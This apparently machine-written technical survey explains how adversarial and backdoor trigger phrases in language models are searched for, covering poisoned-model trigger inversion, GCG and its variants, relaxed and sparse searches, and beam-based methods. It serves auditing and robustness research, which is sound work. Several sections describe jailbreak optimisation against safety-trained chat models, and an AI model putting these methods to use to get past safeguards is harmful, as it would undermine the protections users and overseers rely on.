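# Efficient search for multi-token adversarial trigger phrases in language models

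## Trigger phrases and why they cannot all be tried

A trigger phrase is a short sequence of words or symbols that makes a language model behave in a particular way when someone adds it to the model's input. For example, a sentiment classifier might correctly label an enthusiastic film review as positive. Adding three unrelated words can change the label to negative, even though a person would still read the review as positive. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found three words that cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

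Some trigger phrases work because somebody trained the model on doctored data, while others work without anyone having intended them to. Finding either kind is a search problem, and it is hard mostly because there are so many possible phrases.

### Tokens, loss and gradient

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten tokenizers released between 2018 and 2024, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Recent models tend towards the upper end. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) list 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 196,608 for their own model. Developers like larger vocabularies because they encode the same text in fewer tokens,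 but they also increase the number of possible triggers to search.

The model converts each input token into a token embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. A forward pass runs these embeddings through all the model's layers and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A user can therefore classify a review's sentiment by asking the model whether it is positive or negative and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

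A search needs a number that tells it how close a phrase comes to working. The usual choice is the target loss, the negative log-probability of the output the searcher wants. For a phrase $z$, inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a target output made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is

$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_j, z, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The inner sum adds the log-probabilities of the target's tokens to get the log-probability of the whole target. The outer sum averages over the inputs. Suppose there is one review and the target is the single token "negative". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. A phrase that raises the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.1.

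The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would change if each number in an embedding moved slightly. A single backward pass through the model computes all of these slopes. In image models, a search can follow the slopes directly, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a token can only be replaced by another whole token. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites this difference to explain why image classifiers were the easier place to start. TrojAI was a multi-year programme on detecting hidden triggers in models, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

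### Planted triggers and found triggers

A planted trigger is a phrase that a model learned from poisoned training data. The attacker adds the phrase to some training examples and changes their answers, and the model learns the association. The result is also called a backdoor or trojan. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a poisoned model as one that draws its output from a target distribution $p^t$ if the trigger $T$ occurs in the input, and from its ordinary distribution $p^b$ otherwise. Normal testing therefore shows nothing odd unless the input contains the trigger. Reconstructing the phrase from the trained model alone is called trigger inversion.

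The TrojAI evaluators, who built poisoned models for others to inspect, used both meaningless combinations of words and common idioms as triggers. The meaningless combinations were more specific but easier for people to notice. Idioms passed unnoticed, though an innocent user who happened to write the chosen idiom would also set off the trigger.

A found trigger is a phrase that nobody trained into the model but that a search discovers. The three words found by Wallace and colleagues are an example. Models learn shortcuts from ordinary training data, and some token combinations happen to activate them.

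A phrase that reliably produces errors is weak evidence of tampering by itself, because planted triggers and unplanted weaknesses look much alike from the outside. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme. When an inspection method found an input that reliably produced errors, the cause might be a planted trigger, an unplanted weakness, or poor training. The evaluators tried to make their test models resistant to unplanted triggers so that the planted ones would stand out, but the problem persisted, and the competing teams had to write filters for it.

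The work a search involves also depends on how many texts the trigger must work on. For a single-input trigger, $N = 1$ in the formula above. A universal trigger has to work on many texts, including ones the search never used, and each candidate needs a forward pass on every input in a batch. For universal triggers, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the phrase produces the intended behaviour.

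The other distinction is access, for which *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard terms. With white-box access the searcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while with black-box access the searcher can only send in text and receive text back. Even methods that don't use gradients may need the weights. The scanner Bullwinkel and colleagues built uses only forward passes, but it inspects the model's internal attention patterns, so, as Microsoft notes, it cannot check a proprietary model available only through an API.

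### The size of the search

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ phrases of $k$ tokens. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, give 150,000 as the upper figure for $V$, which allows about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ three-token phrases. A computer that tested 1,000 a second would need about 107,000 years to try them all.

| Tokens in the phrase | Phrases, vocabulary of 32,000 | Phrases, vocabulary of 150,000 | Time for 150,000 at 1,000 tests a second |
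|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 260 days |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 107,000 years |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 16 billion years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ years |

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible phrases by the size of the vocabulary, so adding hardware doesn't help much. A thousand such computers would take 107 years to test every three-token phrase and 16 million years to test every four-token phrase. The rate of 1,000 tests a second is also optimistic for a universal trigger, because if each test covers 50 reviews, that rate requires 50,000 forward passes a second.

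Trimming the vocabulary helps more, because the reduction applies at every position. Li and colleagues restricted their search to English-text tokens, reasoning that an attacker would avoid foreign scripts, which are easy to spot in an English task. That left about 58,000 of the more than 150,000 tokens in Qwen3, a family of open models. The number of three-token phrases falls by a factor of about 17, but trying them all would still take some 6,200 years, which is far too long to be practical.

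The searcher also usually doesn't know how long the phrase is. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a competition on poisoned code-writing models in which entrants could submit triggers of up to ten tokens. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token phrases.

### Why single tokens are a poor guide

Testing every token by itself takes two and a half minutes in the example above. If each token changed the loss by a fixed amount regardless of the tokens around it, we could find the best three-token phrase by running this scan once for each position and combining the best token from each. The three scans would take seven and a half minutes.

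But tokens interact. "Not bad" has a meaning that neither word has alone, and a rare word may be split into several tokens with no clear meaning of their own. Token order also matters. An attacker can deliberately make a trigger depend on a combination of tokens. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that scatters several trigger keys across different parts of the prompt. The model misbehaves only when all of them are present, so a scan of single tokens would miss the backdoor.

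A single-token scan can also miss ordinary planted phrases. When Li and colleagues planted "Tell me seriously" in a sentiment classifier, "seriously" by itself ranked only 830th out of about 30,000 tokens at pushing reviews towards "positive". The top-ranked tokens were mostly words like "Effective" and "adept", which push reviews that way because of their meaning.

Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues took a five-token planted trigger and tried random subsets of its tokens on several poisoned models. In a small 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger worked roughly half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates mainly when three or more of the tokens were present, and a third family, Phi-4-mini, was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training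 method. A single-token scan takes little enough compute to be worth running and will sometimes succeed, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

### Recovering the phrase or recovering the behaviour

Because partial triggers can work, there are two ways to define success. Exact recovery means finding the phrase the attacker planted. Working recovery, which is far easier, means finding any phrase that produces the same behaviour.

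The clearest demonstration is the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organisers fine-tuned language models to contain 1,000 planted triggers each, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants saw all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. The organisers gave each entry two scores from 0 to 1. For recall, they found the submitted phrase most similar to each planted trigger, measured by overlapping runs of words, and averaged these similarities. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received the submitted phrase.

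According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many entrants got a REASR close to 1.0, meaning they could make the model produce nearly any target. But they recovered few of the phrases the organisers had planted. The best recall was about 0.17, against 0.14 for random guessing, which scored above zero only because of accidental overlaps in wording. Maloyan and colleagues likewise found the top methods no better at recall than drawing random sentences that resembled the known triggers.

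The likely explanation is that each target has many working phrases, and the planted ones are a tiny part of them. A search that follows the loss stops at the first one it finds. This fits with the finding in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour in poisoned models.

More information can make exact recovery feasible. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), a search method named SODA recovered some planted triggers in under 1,000 steps, given the model's logits, the raw scores used to compute its output probabilities. But those logits came from runs with the trigger present, and an auditor who has only the model files doesn't have them.

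Bullwinkel and colleagues think a search often does not need to recover the exact trigger phrase, since a partial reconstruction can be enough to expose a compromised model. That seems right for deciding whether to deploy a model that misbehaves. A partial reconstruction is less convincing as proof that someone tampered with the model, because unconstrained searches readily find working phrases that nobody planted. Li and colleagues point out that knowing the exact phrase also makes it easier to catch attackers using the trigger, clean the training data and repair the model.

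### Who searches, and where they can save work

Auditors are one group that searches for trigger phrases. Li and colleagues consider a buyer who has no right to see a model's training data, and a small company that wants to certify a public model before adapting it. TrojAI assumed a similar customer, an agency that outsources development and must check the models it receives. Because training is expensive, many users share the same few models, so one poisoned model can reach all of them.

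Robustness researchers search for triggers in models that nobody is suspected of poisoning. A universal trigger works on any input, so it can reveal a shortcut that the model applies everywhere. An attacker who planted a trigger doesn't need to search for it, but other attackers search for triggers that nobody planted. Universal triggers are particularly useful to them because they can pass these on to people who have no access to the model's weights and don't know how to run a search.

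The computation needed for any search is roughly the number of phrases tested multiplied by the computation per test. A searcher can test fewer phrases by using gradients, embeddings or text leaked by the model to choose a shortlist. Each test can also use fewer inputs, or a score that takes less computation than the full target loss. A searcher may be able to skip most of the search by reusing a phrase found on a different model.

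## Using gradients to choose replacement tokens

Suppose a 20-token phrase partly works, and we want to improve it by changing one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible swaps (20 positions times 32,000 tokens), and testing each one exactly takes a forward pass. At 1,000 tests a second, finding the best single swap would take almost 11 minutes, and a search may need hundreds of swaps.

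The gradients from one backward pass give a rough estimate of how each of the 640,000 swaps would change the loss, so the search only has to test a few hundred promising ones.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Take one position in the phrase and hold the rest of the input fixed. Let $e$ be the embedding of the token now in that position, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$. If the embedding moves by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\delta \cdot g$, which multiplies the movement in each coordinate by the slope in that coordinate and adds up the results. Swapping in a token with embedding $e'$ moves the embedding by $e' - e$, so

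$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)\cdot g.$$

The right-hand side is the first-order estimate, meaning it uses the slopes at the starting point and does not account for how they change along the way. The more negative the estimate, the more the swap should lower the loss.

This saves much work because $g$ doesn't depend on the new token. After one backward pass, ranking the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per token. Wallace and colleagues found that these dot products took less computation than a forward pass in every model they studied. The same backward pass gives the gradients at the other 19 positions.

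Many papers instead represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list of $V$ numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary, and take the gradient with respect to that vector. By the chain rule, the gradient's entry for a token with embedding $e'$ is $e' \cdot g$. This differs from the first-order estimate only by $e \cdot g$, which is the same for every candidate at that position, so the ranking doesn't change.

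A toy example shows how the estimate works and how it can go wrong. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, rather than the hundreds or thousands used in practice. The current token's embedding is (0, 0), the gradient is (−2, 1), and the candidate tokens are A, B and C.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change if the loss curves upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −2 | −1.5 |
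| B | (3, 2) | −4 | +2.5 |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | −1.5 | −1.25 |

Candidate B has the best estimate, since (3 × −2) + (2 × 1) = −4. But the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to B. The last column shows the change if the loss also curves upwards, which adds half the squared length of the step to the estimate. B is by far the longest step, so the most is added to its estimate, and choosing it increases the loss.

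Ordinary gradient descent can handle curvature by taking a smaller step in the same direction. A token search can't rely on smaller steps, because there may be no token a third of the way to B. The estimate is therefore useful for deciding which tokens to test, but not reliable enough for choosing the best one.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

The earliest method in this line, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), relied on the estimates alone. It changed single characters in news stories to mislead a classifier that sorted the stories into four topics. The goal was to raise the loss on the correct topic, so it looked for the highest estimates rather than the lowest.

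HotFlip combines several character changes using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step and extends all of them. It computes a new gradient after each change and scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimated effects on the loss. For a 200-character story with a limit of 20 changes, 10 partial solutions kept at each step and an alphabet of 70 characters, the search needs about 200 forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible change exactly at each step would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

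When Ebrahimi and colleagues used this search to change characters, it made the classifier err with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of stories. Whole words were harder, because changing a word usually changes what a sentence means. When they allowed only near-synonyms with the same part of speech, the search misled a film-review classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. But a trigger phrase is added next to the original text and needn't mean anything, so the search can use the whole vocabulary.

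Wallace and colleagues adapted the method in 2019 to find universal triggers. They started with a phrase that repeated the word "the" and averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, so that the estimate reflected the phrase's effect on all of them. Moving through the phrase from left to right, they shortlisted the tokens with the best estimates at each position, measured the actual loss on the batch for each, and used beam search to keep the best partial phrases. The estimate now only had to get good tokens onto the shortlist, because the actual loss decided between them.

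Longer phrases were more effective but also easier to notice. A single word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, the three-word trigger described earlier cut it to 29%, and ten words cut it to 13%. In another task, models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Adding the word "nobody" made one model label 99.4% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used nearly the same search for a helpful purpose. They wanted to know what a language model had already learned about sentiment before anyone trained it on that task. So they searched for a few tokens which, placed after a film review, would lead the model to fill in a blank with a positive or negative word. Each step worked on one position:

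1. Use the gradient from one batch of reviews to shortlist 10 or 100 tokens for that position.
2. Test each of them with a forward pass on a separate batch.
3. Keep the best token.

Using separate batches for shortlisting and testing makes the search less likely to pick a token because of a quirk in a few reviews. Shin and colleagues also checked the phrase on held-out reviews after every step and returned the best phrase from the whole run. That phrase, a string of unrelated words, let the 355-million-parameter model RoBERTa classify 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

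### How GCG works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They developed it to make chat models comply with requests that safety training had taught them to refuse, but the search can target any output. "Coordinate" means it changes one token position at a time, and "greedy" means it takes the best change it finds at each step without planning ahead.

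With the usual settings, the search starts from a phrase of 20 placeholder tokens and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current phrase to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest first-order estimates. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 candidate swaps.
3. Make 512 new phrases. For each one, pick a position at random, then pick a random token from that position's shortlist and swap it in.
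4. Run a forward pass on each of the 512 phrases to measure its loss.
5. Keep the phrase with the lowest loss and start again from there.

GCG tests 512 of the 640,000 possible swaps at each step, or 0.08%. A 500-step run tests 256,000 phrases, which would take a little over four minutes at 1,000 tests a second. Testing every swap at every step would take 3.7 days at the same rate. With a 200,000-token vocabulary there are four million possible swaps, but GCG still tests only 512, so the quality of the shortlist matters more.

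GCG makes little use of the gradient's ranking of tokens. At a given position, it is as likely to test the token ranked 256th as the one ranked first. This makes sense if tokens near the top are much better on average than random ones but their exact order is unreliable, as in the toy example.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it tests replacements across the whole phrase at each step, while AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of tests per step. The task was to make a model output exact target strings that averaged 16 tokens.

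| Method | Exact matches, Vicuna-7B | Exact matches, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |

This small change probably has such a large effect because many positions have no good swap available at a given step, and AutoPrompt wastes the step whenever it picks one of them. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 search methods with equal compute on random target strings and also found that GCG performed much better than AutoPrompt.

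To find a universal trigger, Zou and colleagues summed the gradients and losses from several inputs. Before summing the gradients, they limited the size of each one so that no single input could dominate the shortlist. They got better results by starting with one input and adding the next only once the phrase worked on the earlier ones.

The basic algorithm doesn't check whether the best of the 512 new phrases beats the current one, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. *GPT, But Backwards*, which tries to recover the input that produced a given output, accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss. A run of 700 steps with 700 candidates each took about 490,700 forward passes.

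GCG searches over tokens rather than text. If someone types in the phrase it finds, the tokenizer may split that phrase into different tokens from the ones the search tested. *Claudini* notes this problem for some of its own results. It matters to auditors because an ordinary user couldn't type a phrase that works only as a list of token IDs.

GCG's settings have changed little since 2023. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the same 256 candidates per position and 512 tests per step, with a ten-token phrase and 250 steps. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) begins with many short searches instead of one long one, but each still ranks swaps by the first-order estimate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a predicted gradient but keeps the rest of the procedure.

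### Better shortlists and larger steps

Since GCG tests so few swaps, one way to improve it is to put better tokens on the shortlist. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weakness in the toy example. The dot product depends on both how well a step lines up with the downhill direction and how long the step is, so a long step can get a good estimate even if it points well away from downhill.

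Cosine similarity measures only the direction of a step, because it divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A step straight downhill scores 1, and a step at right angles to that scores 0. In the toy example, the downhill direction is (2, −1), the opposite of the gradient.

| Candidate | Estimated change in loss | Length of step | Cosine similarity with downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
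| A | −2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| B | −4 | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| C | −1.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

Ranking by dot product selects B, while ranking by cosine similarity selects C. Cosine similarity alone would favour any well-aligned token, even one so close to the current token that the swap changes almost nothing. TAO therefore first keeps the tokens with the highest cosine similarity, then favours those among them with the largest estimated improvement.

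If we keep two tokens in the toy example, C and A remain. TAO then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(s/\gamma)$, where $s$ is the estimated fall in loss and $\gamma$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours the token with the larger $s$. At TAO's default temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 73% for A and 27% for C. A was also the best choice in the earlier table, where the loss curved upwards.

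Xu and colleagues tested this rule separately from the rest of their method and found that it raised success rates and reduced the number of steps. *Claudini* reports more mixed results for a version of TAO that keeps only the selection rule. With default settings, this version reached a lower average loss than GCG on random targets, but GCG did slightly better after the researchers tuned both methods. The rule seems useful, but a well-tuned method can do as well without it.

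A method called MAC changes the gradient itself. Replacing one token can alter the gradient at every other position, so a token that looks promising at one step may look poor at the next. MAC smooths this out with momentum, a running average of the gradients:

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, and the search ranks tokens by $m_t$ instead of $g_t$. With the default $\mu = 0.4$, the newest gradient has a weight of 60%, the one before it 24% and the one before that about 10%. A token now has to score well over several steps to get the top estimate. The drawback is that the older gradients were computed for phrases the search has already changed.

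Two different methods are called I-GCG, which makes comparisons between papers confusing. The one by Xiaojun Jia and colleagues tests single-token swaps as usual, then merges some of the best into one phrase, so several tokens change in one step. It can also start a hard search from a phrase that worked on an easier target. Merging speeds up progress when the swaps are roughly independent. It helps less when two tokens are useful only as a pair, because each one tests badly alone and is never selected for merging.

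I-GCG, by Qizhang Li and colleagues, changes how the gradient passes back through the model. Each layer of a language model adds its result to its input, so the gradient flows back both directly through the addition and through the layer's own calculations. I-GCG shrinks the part that comes through the calculations, by half in the default setting. One plausible reason this helps is that the direct route is linear. A first-order estimate is exact for a linear function, so the gradient from this route should stay more accurate over the large jump from one token to another.

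### Mixing tokens instead of swapping them

All the methods so far move from one real phrase to another. The alternative is relaxation, which lets the search pass through inputs that aren't text at all. Each position holds a mixture of tokens, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings:

$$e(\pi) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} \pi_v\, e_v,$$

where $\pi_v$ is the weight on token $v$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A model can process this average as easily as any other embedding, although it corresponds to no possible text. The loss now changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent works. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 there are 640,000 weights, one for each swap that GCG might consider, and a single backward pass shows how to adjust all of them together.

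Some researchers drop the mixtures and let each position hold any vector, known as a soft token. Every real phrase is also a possible set of soft tokens, so the lowest loss that soft tokens can reach is at least as low as the best phrase's. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) uses soft tokens as an upper bound on how well a phrase could do. Akar looked for phrases that affect a model's activations in the same way as a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour. A phrase made of real tokens matched the steering vector's effect almost perfectly for answering in German, but less closely for not refusing requests. So how much worse real tokens do than soft tokens seems to depend on the behaviour.

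A search over mixtures has to keep the weights valid while it adjusts them. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, did this with a function called Gumbel-softmax, in a method named GBDA. The search adjusts an unrestricted score $\theta_v$ for each token and converts the scores into weights:

$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_v + n_v)/T\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((\theta_u + n_u)/T\big)}.$$

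The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. Ignoring the noise $n_v$, suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.1, the top token gets more than 99.99%, so the mixture is almost a real token. The noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token come out on top as often as its score implies. The search therefore tries different combinations instead of settling on one too early.

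Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on text classifiers. GBDA rewrote the input itself, with penalties for unnatural wording and changes in meaning, and cut one news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. Each search produces a set of probabilities from which one can draw many texts. Some of these texts fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so Guo and colleagues kept drawing and testing until one worked or they reached a limit.

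Projected gradient descent (PGD) updates the weights directly. It takes an ordinary gradient step, which may produce invalid weights, and then moves to the nearest valid mixture. For example, if a step takes the weights of three tokens from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.4, −0.1), the nearest valid mixture is (0.75, 0.25, 0). Unlike the exponentials in GBDA, this projection can set a weight to exactly zero, which removes that token from the mixture. Wallace and colleagues tried PGD in 2019 but found that token swaps guided by the first-order estimate converged faster. A version for today's language models appeared in 2024.

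### Why rounding can spoil a good solution

Every relaxed search has to end with real tokens. The simplest way is to round each position to the token with the largest weight. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that rounding raises the loss sharply. The best mixtures usually spread their weight over many tokens, so rounding moves the embedding far from the point the search optimised.

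Another two-dimensional example shows how bad this can be. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from (0, 0), and the vocabulary has three tokens, D, E and F.

| Input | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token D | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Token E | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Token F | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Half D, half E | (0, 0) | 0 |

The best mixture is half D and half E, which has a loss of zero. Rounding it gives either D or E, with a loss of 4. The best real token is F, but its weight in the best mixture is zero, because any amount of F would move the average away from (0, 0). So the relaxed search finds the best mixture, but rounding turns it into the worst phrase available, and more optimisation wouldn't help.

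Rounding a multi-token phrase also changes every position at once. Each token's effect depends on the others, so a weight that worked with the mixtures at other positions may not work after those mixtures are rounded.

The experiments by Zou and colleagues show how much this matters when the target is strict. They ran GBDA and another relaxation, PEZ, on the same exact-string task as GCG. Neither produced an exact match on either model, even with 16 phrases optimised in parallel for each target and the best one kept. On Vicuna-7B the final loss was 2.9 for GBDA and 2.3 for PEZ, against 0.1 for GCG. GBDA's good results on classifiers are consistent with this, because a classifier has only a few possible answers and a rough solution may be enough to produce a wrong one, while an exact string requires every output token to be right.

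PEZ fails even though it is designed to handle rounding. As Akar explains, it keeps a continuous vector for each position but rounds them all to real tokens before each gradient calculation. The search therefore always measures the loss of a real phrase, but it applies the gradient from that phrase to the continuous vectors, which are at a different point. The rounded phrase also stays the same until one of the vectors becomes closer to a different token, so until then the search provides no new information about other phrases.

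### Narrowing the mixtures gradually

A more successful approach is to allow broad mixtures early in the search and narrow them as it goes on, so that little is left to round at the end. Hu and colleagues call their version Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained Optimization, or ADC. After each gradient step it keeps only the $S$ largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The limit $S$ depends on how many of the target's tokens the model still gets wrong:

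$$S = \exp(\text{number of wrong target tokens}).$$

For a ten-token target with every token wrong, $S$ is about 22,000, which hardly restricts a vocabulary of 32,000. It falls to 148 with five wrong, about 7 with two wrong, and 1 with none wrong, which leaves a single real token at each position. The limit is therefore loosest when the search is furthest from a solution. If $S$ isn't a whole number, ADC gives different positions different limits. For example, if $S$ is 1.2 and the phrase has 20 tokens, four positions may mix two tokens while the other 16 hold one each.

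Hu and colleagues also argue against GBDA's use of exponentials to produce the weights. With exponentials, the gradient with respect to a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so a weight close to zero barely changes and the token is unlikely to return. ADC adjusts the weights directly, so a token dropped at one step can return at the next. It also uses very large steps and strong momentum to avoid getting stuck in poor solutions.

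An ADC step takes one forward and one backward pass on the mixture, plus a forward pass to test the rounded phrase. Hu and colleagues count forward and backward passes equally, so a step takes three passes and a 5,000-step run takes 15,000. A GCG run takes about 257,000 passes, counted the same way. ADC can therefore run from 16 starting points with 93% of the passes in one GCG run. In their tests on three chat models, ADC succeeded at least as often as GCG, with by far the largest gain on Llama-2. On the random targets in *Claudini*, however, the two methods had nearly the same average loss.

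ADC makes slow progress once the loss is low, because its steps are too large for fine adjustments. GCG is better suited to that stage, since it tests individual swaps exactly. Hu and colleagues therefore ran ADC from eight starting points and used GCG to refine the best result for 100 more steps. This took 67% of the computation of a standard GCG run, with similar success rates.

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) instead narrow the mixtures by lowering the temperature. Their method, Soft-GCG, uses the same Gumbel-softmax function as GBDA. In one version, the temperature falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.1. In another, it falls slowly from 2.5 to 0.5 over the first three-quarters of the run, then quickly to 0.01. By the end, each position is close to a single token, so picking the highest-scoring token should change little.

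Soft-GCG was roughly 33 times faster than GCG on the same hardware, taking about 2.5 minutes instead of 81, and had a higher success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But Cakar and colleagues produced only one phrase per configuration in their long runs, so luck may account for some of the difference in success. They also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless. Stopping the model from refusing is much easier than making it produce an exact string, so the result doesn't show that lowering the temperature would have made GBDA succeed in the test by Zou and colleagues.

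The method also did worse on the larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family, with success rates of 58% at 1 billion parameters, 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues suggest that Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens may be part of the difficulty, because Soft-GCG has to learn a score for every token at every position, or over five million scores for a 20-token phrase. But all the Gemma 3 models have the same vocabulary, so its size can't explain why success fell as the models grew. Differences in safety training may matter more, but the experiment can't separate them from other effects of scale.

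Relaxation can also be combined with the refinements to GCG. *Claudini* gave AI agents a library of published search methods, asked them to write better ones, and scored the results on random target strings. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on Kimi K2.6, independently combined ADC's gradually narrowing mixtures with a milder form of the gradient scaling from Qizhang Li and colleagues' I-GCG.

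## Growing a phrase one token at a time

GCG and the relaxed searches start with a full-length phrase and keep improving it, so an auditor has to guess the length of a planted trigger in advance. Greedy accretion avoids this problem by starting with single tokens and building the phrase up:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a one-token phrase.
2. Keep the best $N$, usually 10 or 20.
3. Extend each of these by one token, trying every token in the vocabulary at every position.
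4. Score the longer phrases and keep the best $N$ again.
5. Repeat until an extra token barely improves the best score.

This is a beam search, like the one in HotFlip, but each step adds a token instead of changing one. It needs only the score's value, not its gradient. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software toolkit for trigger searches, calls such methods zeroth-order.

Keeping several phrases at each step matters because part of a good phrase can rank below other candidates. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted "Tell me seriously" in sentiment classifiers and searched for it with $N = 20$. In one model, "seriously" ranked fifth among single tokens, "Tell seriously" ranked eighth among pairs, and the full phrase ranked second among triples. If the search had kept only the top four tokens, it would have dropped "seriously" at the first step and could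 not have found the phrase.

### How much work it saves

Suppose the vocabulary has 58,000 tokens and $N = 20$. The first step takes one scan, meaning one pass through the vocabulary. At the second step, the new token can go before or after the old one, so each of the 20 phrases needs two scans. At the third step, the new token can go in three places, so each phrase needs three scans.

| Phrase length | Scans | Phrases tested | Possible phrases |
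|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.3 million | 3.4 billion |
| 3 | 60 | 3.5 million | 195 trillion |
| 4 | 80 | 4.6 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |

Building a three-token phrase takes 101 scans, or about 5.9 million tests instead of 195 trillion. The number of scans grows roughly with the square of the phrase's length, so a ten-token phrase would take only 1,081.

The count of 101 scans leaves out the 80 needed to check that a fourth token doesn't help. An auditor who doesn't know which answer the attacker wanted also has to repeat the whole search for each possible answer.

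### BEAST

A search can save more work by trying only part of the vocabulary at each step. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, which samples a few likely next tokens from the model's own predictions for each phrase in the beam, adds each token to the end of the phrase, and scores the results.

With 15 phrases in the beam and 15 samples for each, every added token takes 225 tests. A 20-token phrase takes about 4,300 tests, while a 500-step GCG run takes 256,000. The phrases are also easier to read, because each token is a plausible continuation of the text before it.

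This shortcut is less suitable for recovering a planted trigger, because the attacker chose the phrase and the model may assign it a low probability as a continuation. If BEAST fails to sample one of the trigger's tokens at that token's position, it cannot insert the token later. An auditor who wants the exact phrase therefore has more reason to run full scans.

### Words that suit the target class

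Li and colleagues built their 2026 method, CSO-LLM, on greedy accretion with full scans. It applies to language models used as classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of one-token answers. The auditor needs the model's weights and a small set of clean, labelled examples, but not the training data or a clean model for comparison.

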